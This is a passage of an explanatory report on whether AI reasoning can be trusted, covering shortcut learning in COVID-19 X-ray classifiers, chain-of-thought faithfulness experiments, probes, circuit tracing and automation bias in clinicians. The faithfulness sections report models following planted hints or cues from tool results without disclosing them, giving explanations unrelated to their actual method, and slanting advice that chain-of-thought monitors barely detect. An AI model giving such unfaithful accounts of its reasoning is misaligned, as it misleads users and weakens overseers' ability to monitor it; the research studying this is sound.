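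They then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimate for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Its estimate for the positive image fell only slightly and stayed near 99%, so the network did not rely on the marker alone. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect.

Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both collections, so some of the 0.76 may also come from shortcuts. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease.

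These systems probably did not harm many patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", although hospitals had installed at least one of the models, COVID-Net, for unclear purposes.

Better data can remove particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 follow-up, used classifiers that each look for one kind of cue. It reports that image sharpness and contrast revealed the answer in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. However, each classifier can find only the cue it was built for. More data does not reliably remove shortcuts either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a 2025 paper which notes that shortcuts also affect models for other diseases.

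### Medicine without explanations

The opposing argument is that people often have good reason to trust things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and how it works is still uncertain.

Plausible explanations have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials eventually proved them wrong. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, yet they stopped a large trial early because people who took the supplements developed cancer and died at higher rates.

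On this view, careful testing is a better basis for trust than explanation where people understand causes poorly. Insisting on an explanation can also lead to deaths. If an unexplained system detects 95 of every 100 tumours and an explainable one detects 90, a hospital that insists on the explainable one misses five more in every 100. Doctors can't always explain their own judgement either. An experienced clinician may adjust a treatment for age and other illnesses without being able to say exactly how.

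Defenders of this argument would still test a system on data from varied hospitals, compare it with current practice in a trial, restrict it to the use they had tested, and keep checking it afterwards. They would say that the pneumonia project's mistake was to train a model to predict deaths under normal care when the aim was to find out who could safely do without that care. That mistake can be noticed without looking inside the model. This is a good answer, but it gives only a general warning, while the readable rule also identified a group of patients who were in danger.

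The comparison with drugs has two weaknesses. Aspirin acts on the human body, which works much the same way in every hospital, whereas a classifier may depend on how one hospital labels its X-rays. A randomised trial also assigns treatment by chance, which breaks the link between the treatment and other differences between patients, while a test on old X-rays leaves such links in place.

### Computational reliabilism

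In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend, on philosophical grounds, trusting processes that nobody can follow. They write about computer simulations, which can involve far more steps than a person could check. If a belief were justified only when someone had checked every step behind it, nobody could justifiably believe the result of a large simulation.

Computational reliabilism holds that a person is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of an espresso machine illustrates the idea. A good espresso is more likely to be followed by another if the machine is reliable than if an unreliable machine made it by luck. The customer doesn't need to know how the reliable machine works to expect another good cup.

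Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification checks that the program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation compares its results with the real world.
- Robustness analysis checks whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when infections would peak but differed by 5% to 10% on how many people would catch the disease.
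- A history of successes and failures shows how well the techniques have worked before.
- Expert knowledge helps in choosing the assumptions and in judging whether the results are plausible.

They consider expert knowledge weak on its own, and verification and validation stronger. They also require a reason to believe that each source is reliable.

This is a much higher standard than a good test score. The COVID-19 networks would fail it, because validation has to cover the conditions in which people will use the system. A neural network is also harder to verify than a simulation. The builders of a simulation can check their program against the equations it should solve, but nobody wrote equations for how COVID-19 looks on an X-ray. Agreement between networks is also weak evidence if they learned from the same images, because they may rely on the same shortcut.

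Reliabilism also leaves open how broadly to describe the process, which philosophers call the generality problem. The same network may be reliable at "reading X-rays from this hospital" and unreliable at "reading X-rays". A deployer has this problem whenever it relies on a supplier's accuracy figure, because it has to decide whether its own cases are the same kind as those the supplier tested.

### The case for readable models

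Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use interpretable models, whose reasoning people can follow, for decisions with serious consequences. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin thinks adding explanations to black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm.

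*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes a similar position. It notes that machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and choosing advertisements, where a few errors matter little. It argues that high-stakes decisions probably never require a black box, and recommends trying to build an equally accurate interpretable model. It says most people never try to do this.

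Caruana and colleagues' results give this position some support. On the pneumonia data, their readable model had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. In a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable model scored 0.783 and the best of the less readable methods scored 0.784. In both tasks there was hardly any need to choose between accuracy and readability, the choice that worries defenders of black boxes.

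However, both tasks used tables of named factors, such as age and blood pressure. No one has a readable model that can draft a contract or summarise a case file, so for most work with language models the alternative to a black box is a person. Larger models are also harder to read. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that added most to each patient's risk.

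A readable model can also mislead people who treat its patterns as causes. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. The first jump may reflect retirement and changes in insurance. The second may reflect how doctors treat very old patients, or it may be an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that their model's patterns are correlations. People can also fail to recognise bad patterns, as the 1990s team did with two of them.

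These objections limit Rudin's case but don't refute it. An organisation that wants to score people's risk from a few dozen named factors should try a readable model first and use a black box only if it is clearly more accurate.

### Three uses for an explanation

People disagree partly because they want explanations for different purposes. They may want to predict when a system will fail, to correct it, or to give reasons to someone its decision affects.

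Measuring accuracy on cases like those the system will meet can partly predict failure. This requires a new test for each site and each important group of patients or customers. Predicting failure is much easier if the deployer knows the cue. In the invented example, the deployer could count how often the cue held at a new site, find that it held in 40% of cases, and calculate the 69.2% accuracy before using the system there.

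Accuracy is less useful for correcting a system, because a low score shows that something is wrong but not what. The pneumonia team could change the asthma weight because they knew about the rule. Without that knowledge, a developer can only change the data or the model and test again, and may replace one shortcut with another. Deployers usually can't alter a system they bought, but if they know which kinds of cases are unsafe, they can stop using it for those.

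A system's record of accuracy doesn't give a person reasons for a decision. A woman whose loan application is rejected doesn't learn why from hearing that the system is right 95% of the time. She needs to know which facts counted against her, so that she can correct any that are wrong or argue that they shouldn't matter. Some laws require such reasons. The reasons must also be the ones that produced the decision, or she may spend months correcting something that made no difference.

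### When an unexplained answer is acceptable

An organisation can accept an unexplained answer if an independent check shows that it is right. Multiplying the six primes proved that they were the factors, however the model had found them. But the check has to cover what the organisation wants. In Khaitan and colleagues' test, two proofs passed a computer check but answered faulty versions of the intended problems.

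Without such a check, an organisation can still rely on a good record if conditions are stable and it observes outcomes quickly. A company that predicts which deliveries will be late learns within days whether each prediction was right. If it used the invented system at the new site, it would expect two or three errors in the first 50 cases, based on the test record. It would find about 15 and could stop using the system. If outcomes took a year to appear and the system handled 50 cases every working day, it would make almost 4,000 errors in that time.

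Even fast feedback is not enough if the first few errors would do serious harm, or if the organisation sees only some of the outcomes. A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether those it refused would have. It could refuse good customers for years without its record getting worse.

Using a system can also change the conditions that made its record good. Using the pneumonia networks would have changed those conditions even in the hospitals that supplied their data, once doctors there began treating asthma patients as low-risk.

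## Can a model's explanation or internal state reveal its reasons?

A language model will explain almost any answer on request. The explanation helps people predict the model's failures or justify its decisions only if it is faithful, meaning that it gives the model's actual reasons. Experiments show that explanations often aren't faithful. Researchers can also look for reasons in a model's internal activations, but so far they have learned more about whether an answer is likely to be right than about why the model gave it.

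### Planting a hint

The standard test of faithfulness gives a model a reason for an answer and checks whether its explanation mentions that reason. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. All 12 are open-weight, so anyone can download them or see their full reasoning. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a four-option question without a hint.
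2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If its answer changes to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those answers only, a second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it presents the hint as a reason.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, when they gave models misleading cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young, the cues influenced the models' answers but never appeared in their explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers the hint influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation does not show that it is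 complete.

The newer models Young tested did better on average, acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of the answers it influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of this variation. The rate also depended on the kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
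| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag beside the question gives this as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models least often mentioned the two hints that office staff are most likely to give by accident. Staff often tell a model what a senior colleague thinks, or continue a conversation in which it has already given an answer.

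The percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The acknowledgement rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3% under a looser method that accepted any mention of the hint's distinctive wording. The models evidently mentioned the professor in most chains of thought, but in many of these they then justified the answer as if the professor's view had played no part. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show whether models have become more faithful. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case the model was right to leave the hint out of its chain of thought.

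All these hints pointed to wrong answers. A hint that points to the right answer can lead a model to answer correctly for the wrong reasons, and models may disclose such hints even less often. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### What the user sees

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold the raw chain of thought, so many users never see it. When OpenAI published the reasoning behind a celebrated mathematical proof that year, it released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

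Models mention the hint much less often in their final answers than in their chains of thought. Young searched both texts for words that would reveal the hint, such as "professor", and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working, but the user doesn't learn about the hint either way.

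In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three closed models from 2025 as an outside customer could, by sending questions and reading the replies. They used 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B."

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Followed a wrong hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
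|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 69 points | 51% |

It can be reasonable for a model to trust a user who says what the correct answer is, but the explanations were misleading because they gave medical reasons for an answer that came from the user. When the hint was correct, all three models scored 99% or 100%, which was 8 to 14 percentage points higher than without it. Those extra right answers don't show how the models would do without the hint.

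Reasoning models seem to disclose more than other models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often in their reasoning. A customer who can't see that reasoning benefits little from this disclosure.

### Cues inside documents

In office use, a cue is more likely to appear in an email or a retrieved file than in a line marked "Hint". *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions that have no single right answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained a cue to what the user would like to hear. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from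 which the model could infer them. It appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as the output of a mailbox search.

Gema and colleagues looked for a record in the chain of thought that the model had decided to tailor its answer, which is stricter than looking for a mention of the cue. Their main measure is the share of all answers that follow the cue without such a record:

unrecorded share = share that follow the cue × (1 − share of those with a record)

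If half of a model's answers follow the cue, and the chain of thought records the decision in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the cue with no record of the decision.

In all 15 models, this share was higher when the cue came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the user's views than when a summary stated them. An assistant that reads a client's emails before giving advice may therefore slant the advice without recording that it did so. An automated monitor that read the chain of thought was hardly better at detecting this than one that didn't.

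Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and say how it had shaped the answer, but this did not reliably help. The gap between how well the models recorded cues from tools and cues from the user's message narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models had become worse at recording cues from the user's message.

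In some of the unrecorded cases, the answer may have matched the cue by coincidence, leaving no decision to record. The cues came in opposed pairs (liberal and conservative, for example), so a model that ignored them and took a side could match about half. Across the four conditions, between 43% and 58% of answers matched. Some of these matches were probably coincidences even though Gema and colleagues kept only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without a cue.

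### Explanations written after the answer

Users often ask a model to explain an answer it has already given, so the explanation cannot have produced the answer. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines such explanations with a method called MATCHA, which inserts stray fragments of text into a question and then replaces some of them with fragments that should disturb the explanation but not the answer. It chooses the replacements by calculating how each fragment affects the model's output probabilities. A second model checks that the question still means roughly the same thing.

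In one example, Joan has nine balloons, Sally has five and Jessica has two. After MATCHA scattered fragments such as "amps-bal" through the question, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 still gave the correct total of 16. The explanation that followed included two balloons for someone called "Amps-bal", a total of 18, and a remark that the totals didn't match.

The table shows what happened to questions that five small models had answered correctly before the change, averaged over three sets of questions.

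| Model | Right answer, sound explanation | Right answer, faulty explanation | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 56.1% | 13.7% | 30.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 11.9% | 42.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.6% | 11.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1% | 3.7% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 42.2% | 11.1% | 46.7% |

The middle column shows that an answer can survive a change that ruins its explanation. But the answer itself failed far more often, so "robust answers" in the title overstates the result. Choosing the fragments carefully also added little. On Llama-3-8B and a set of school mathematics problems, random fragments produced a right answer with a faulty explanation in 10.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for the full method.

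*Brittlebench* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. Altering the questions lowered the quality of models' reasoning in this study too, but on every benchmark correct answers tended to come with better reasoning. Another language model scored the reasoning, and such judges can be lenient when the final answer is right. Still, the two studies together suggest that answers and explanations are loosely connected, which is a weaker claim than that models invent explanations after the fact.

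### Steps that do not affect the answer

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the chain could in principle produce the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of each step in such chains by slightly changing the numbers in it. Quanta Magazine reported the paper's finding that 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to benchmark mathematics questions.

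They stop the model right after the step, ask for its answer, and record the probability it gives to the answer it reached with the full chain. They do this with the step intact and with its numbers altered. They then repeat both measurements with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too, because the model might otherwise get the information it needs from those steps. The probabilities below are invented.

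| | Step intact | Step altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The step's score is the average of the two differences, here 0.16. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron 3 Super. Some of these steps were checks. A model could write "let me verify this", carry out the check correctly, and then give an answer that did not depend on the result.

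The method probably undercounts useful early steps. A model a third of the way through a problem may be unable to solve it even when the latest step is left unaltered, so that step scores close to zero even if everything afterwards depends on it. Later steps did score higher on average. But undercounting doesn't fully explain the low scores, because Nemotron 3 Super kept most of its accuracy when Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps. When they deleted high-scoring steps instead, accuracy fell quickly.

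The same pattern appears in decisions about safety. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cut chains of thought short at different points and sampled eight final responses from each point. In four open models, most segments of the chain had little effect on whether the model refused a request or complied. Many of those requests may have been so clearly harmful or harmless that the models didn't need to reason about them.

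### When a task needs its written steps

Defenders of chains of thought reply that a model can ignore its written steps only when it doesn't need them. When a task is too hard to do in one go, the model has to store intermediate results somewhere, and the chain of thought is the obvious place. Following a hint takes no reasoning, so hint tests may show chains of thought at their least informative. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be very useful for monitoring even if it is an imperfect record.

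The MATCHA experiments, which required models to answer before they reasoned, give some support for this. Llama-3-8B answered 80.5% of single-step arithmetic problems correctly, but only 16.1% of problems that needed several steps. In a smaller example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" after spelling the word out.

However, even if a model needs to write a chain of thought, the text may not need to make sense. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked as well as a readable chain of thought. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. William Merrill, who worked on the dots experiment, told the magazine, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any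 sense." The researchers Quanta interviewed acknowledged that findings from small open models may not carry over to the best commercial ones.

Models don't reliably disclose more when they reason more, either. In the tests by Gema and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B followed cues without disclosing it 5 to 12 percentage points less often at high reasoning effort than at medium, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change between its two effort settings.

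The reply is convincing for tasks where a reader can see each step use the result of the previous one, as in a long calculation. It is much weaker for a judgement such as whether to shortlist a candidate, because a model can make that judgement without writing anything, and the written reasons may not have influenced it.

### Training a probe

A probe looks for a signal in the model's activations, whether or not the model puts it into words. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their questions came from MATH, from two sets of general-knowledge questions (MMLU and TriviaQA), and from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. They built each probe as follows:

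1. The model answers a question 50 times, and the share of correct answers becomes the target.
2. The researchers record the activations at one layer when the model has read the question but has not started to answer.
3. A standard statistical method, ridge regression, finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the target. It penalises large weights, so that the probe doesn't simply memorise the examples.
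4. The researchers test the probe on new questions.

A real probe has thousands of weights, but this example uses two. Suppose the probe multiplies the first activation by 0.3 and the second by −0.1, then adds 0.2. If the activations are 2 and 1, the estimated accuracy is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7, or 70%.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's reading along a single direction correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy, although nobody had asked the model how sure it was. Miao and Ungar trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model would state. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights, which is 1 if their directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, was below 0.04 at every layer.

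In the two-weight example, a confidence probe with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 would be at right angles to the accuracy probe, because 0.3 × 0.1 + (−0.1) × 0.3 = 0. If the first activation rises by 1 and the second by 3, the predicted confidence rises by one point and the estimated accuracy does not change. A model built like this could state any level of confidence, whatever the value of its accuracy signal.

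Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so a low cosine similarity means only that the two signals look unrelated. It doesn't show that something keeps them apart. Miao and Ungar also compared ten directions for each signal, and found the two sets about as far apart as random ones.

In another comparison, the directions for accuracy and confidence were partly aligned (0.26) when the model only rated its confidence, but opposed (−0.63) when it also solved the problem in the same response. It may therefore be better to ask for confidence in a separate request, though the comparison comes from one small model.

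### Steering stated confidence

A probe shows only that a pattern in the activations correlates with some property. To find out whether the pattern has any effect, researchers have to change it. Miao and Ungar compared a model's activations when it stated high and low confidence about the same question, and used the average difference as a steering vector. Adding different multiples of this vector to Llama's activations as it wrote moved its average stated confidence on MATH between 18% and 86%, so the direction does affect the confidence the model states.

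The researchers then used the probe to estimate how likely the model was to be right on each question, and chose the amount of steering that should make the model state that figure. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on MATH.

| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

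Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but their figures range from 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold. Each stated confidence is also an average of 50 steered responses, which few deployers would pay for. It might be better for a deployer with access to the activations to show its reviewers the probe's estimate directly, though the comparison on MATH doesn't include that option.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information they need but fail to report it. The steering experiments only partly support this, because they changed the confidence signal and never the accuracy signal. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with accuracy, such as the topic of the question. It also reads the activations before the model answers, so it estimates how hard the question is for the model and can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one.

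A bigger limitation for a reviewer worried about wrong reasons is that the probe learns from answers marked right or wrong, and a lucky guess or a shortcut counts as right. A high estimate is therefore a reason to expect a correct answer on similar questions, but it is not evidence that the model's reasons are sound.

Zhao and colleagues used steering to study whether a model uses the steps it writes, which is closer to studying its reasons. They found a direction in the activations that separated high-scoring steps from decorative ones. When they pushed the activations in that direction for altered steps that a model had ignored, the model followed the error in 14% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the problems, compared with 2% to 22% for a push in a random direction. These figures are from whichever layer worked best, so they overstate how well the method works, but they suggest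 that the activations contain some information about which steps the model uses.

### Tracing a calculation

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow the computation that leads to a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network, which is easier to interpret, to imitate parts of the model. Its units, called features, tend to respond to things a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers mapped the active features and how strongly each one affected the others and the output.

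One prompt asked for 36 + 59. Some of the model's features estimated the rough size of the total, while others worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is valid, so a reader who checked it would be right to accept 95, but it is not the method the model used. The model had presumably learned to add and to explain addition from different material, and nothing in its training forced its explanation to match its method.

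The same research suggests a mechanism for some confident errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features that favoured declining to answer, which were active by default unless a familiar name suppressed them. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but said it didn't know when asked about an unknown name, Michael Batkin. The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Name recognition serves as a proxy for knowing the answer, and it is less reliable for people who are only moderately famous.

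The team tested this account by intervention. When they artificially activated the features for known answers, the model claimed that Michael Batkin plays chess.

Circuit tracing is still far from practical for routine review. The maps describe the imitation network, which may not work the way the model does, so the researchers have to confirm them by changing the model itself. Anthropic has said that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that people need several hours to understand the map for a prompt of a few dozen words. A contract review involves thousands of words and many separate judgements. The researchers reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

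### Changing the inputs

A deployer that uses a closed model through an interface can't see the model's activations, so it can't train a probe or trace a circuit. It can still change the inputs and compare the outputs, as Afolabi and colleagues did with their hints.

Suppose a lender wants to know whether a model's recommendations depend on where applicants live. It first runs 200 files twice without changing anything, and the recommendation differs in 6 of them because the model's answers vary a little. It then runs the files with a postcode from another district, and the recommendation differs from the original in 30. About 6 of those changes would be expected even with the same postcode, so the other 24 suggest that the postcode affects about one recommendation in eight. If none of the 200 explanations mentions the district, the lender also knows that they leave out something that matters.

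The results of removing a reason are harder to interpret than the results of changing one. Afolabi and colleagues asked the three medical models to support each step of their explanations with a quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the explanations were often unfaithful. But a good doctor who based a diagnosis on three typical symptoms would keep it if one were missing.

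Accuracy fell slightly in all three models after the removals. The paper nevertheless reports that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, because it compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. Each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers.

A tester gets a clearer result by reversing the evidence behind the model's stated reason, for example by changing a normal blood test into an abnormal one that should alter the diagnosis. Lotfinia and colleagues did this by swapping in an X-ray that called for the opposite answer. The altered file should still look real, since a model's reaction to a blacked-out line may not show how it treats ordinary files. The change should also go where the information would normally appear. A lender whose model reads bank statements should alter the statement, because a model that mentions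 a cue in the prompt may not mention the same cue in a document.

Such tests reveal only the influences that someone thinks to test for. The lender in the example would learn about the influence of postcodes, but it would not discover that the model also favoured applicants who wrote longer letters.

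## Do human and machine reviewers catch the two failures?

Changing a model's inputs takes time and a good idea of what to change, so most organisations rely on staff or a second AI model to review everyday work. In experiments, people often accepted confident errors, even in their own field. AI reviewers caught most wrong answers when given the right answer for comparison, but this did not noticeably help them find flawed reasoning behind a right answer.

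### Physicians with flawed advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of how physicians use ChatGPT's diagnoses, held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

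Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They judged the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

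These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was probably larger among physicians who read the advice.

However, the trial compared flawed advice with correct advice and had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Its results therefore don't show how much of the gap arose because correct advice helped and how much because flawed advice did harm. If the physicians would have averaged 75% on their own, correct advice raised their scores by about ten points and flawed advice barely lowered them. If they would have averaged 85%, correct advice added nothing and flawed advice lowered their scores by about 12 points. The paper attributes the gap to automation bias, but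 some physicians given flawed advice may not have had a better diagnosis of their own.

The trial also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped. It does show that, even after 20 hours of training, participants did worse with flawed advice than with correct advice. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way of prompting them to check more carefully.

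### Reading scans with and without AI

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar experiment on mammograms, which Dratsch and colleagues ran in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested category beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making its first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

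This experiment also compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, rather than with no AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, when the right rating was "unremarkable". The table shows how often readers in each experiment gave the right rating.

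| Readers' experience | Mammograms, correct suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The inexperienced readers of brain scans clearly did worse with the false finding than they had alone, so at least in this group the AI caused errors on scans that the readers would otherwise have judged correctly. The very experienced readers did no worse on average. But each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 ratings, and in the mammogram experiment even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half the cases in which the suggestion was wrong.

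Experience may even make a reader more vulnerable to a machine's errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study by Povyakalo and colleagues of software that marks suspicious areas on scans. The software raised the share of abnormal cases found by the least discerning readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the share found by the six most discerning by 14.5 points. An organisation therefore can't assume that its best reviewers will catch the errors that others miss.

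People also follow wrong advice from other people. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, clinicians received advice written by humans, some of it labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made them less accurate however it was labelled. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

### When people reject good advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both members of the American public and cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. Participants did an identification task, giving their own answer before they received the advice. By the paper's measure, the rate of automation bias was 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets.

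These participants answered before they received advice, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion along with the mammogram. Having an answer to defend may explain why so few participants switched. Rejecting correct advice is also a problem, and the cadets were about as reluctant as the public to follow it, even though they were better at resisting wrong advice.

The choice of participants also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several experiments showing automation bias used paid online workers, on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three experiments with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it, and four that found none also used experts. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check. This is a fair criticism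 of the online experiments, but it doesn't explain the mammogram results, because those readers were radiologists doing something close to their normal work.

### Spotting an error and understanding one

The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), did use online workers, and it shows which kinds of error they miss. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants saw a table and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" ("Scope" is the category of emissions), and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the AI's supposed suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task.

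Participants caught the error 82% of the time when the suggestion misspelt a number, for example by confusing two digits, and about 77% of the time when it gave a number from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule for valid figures, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

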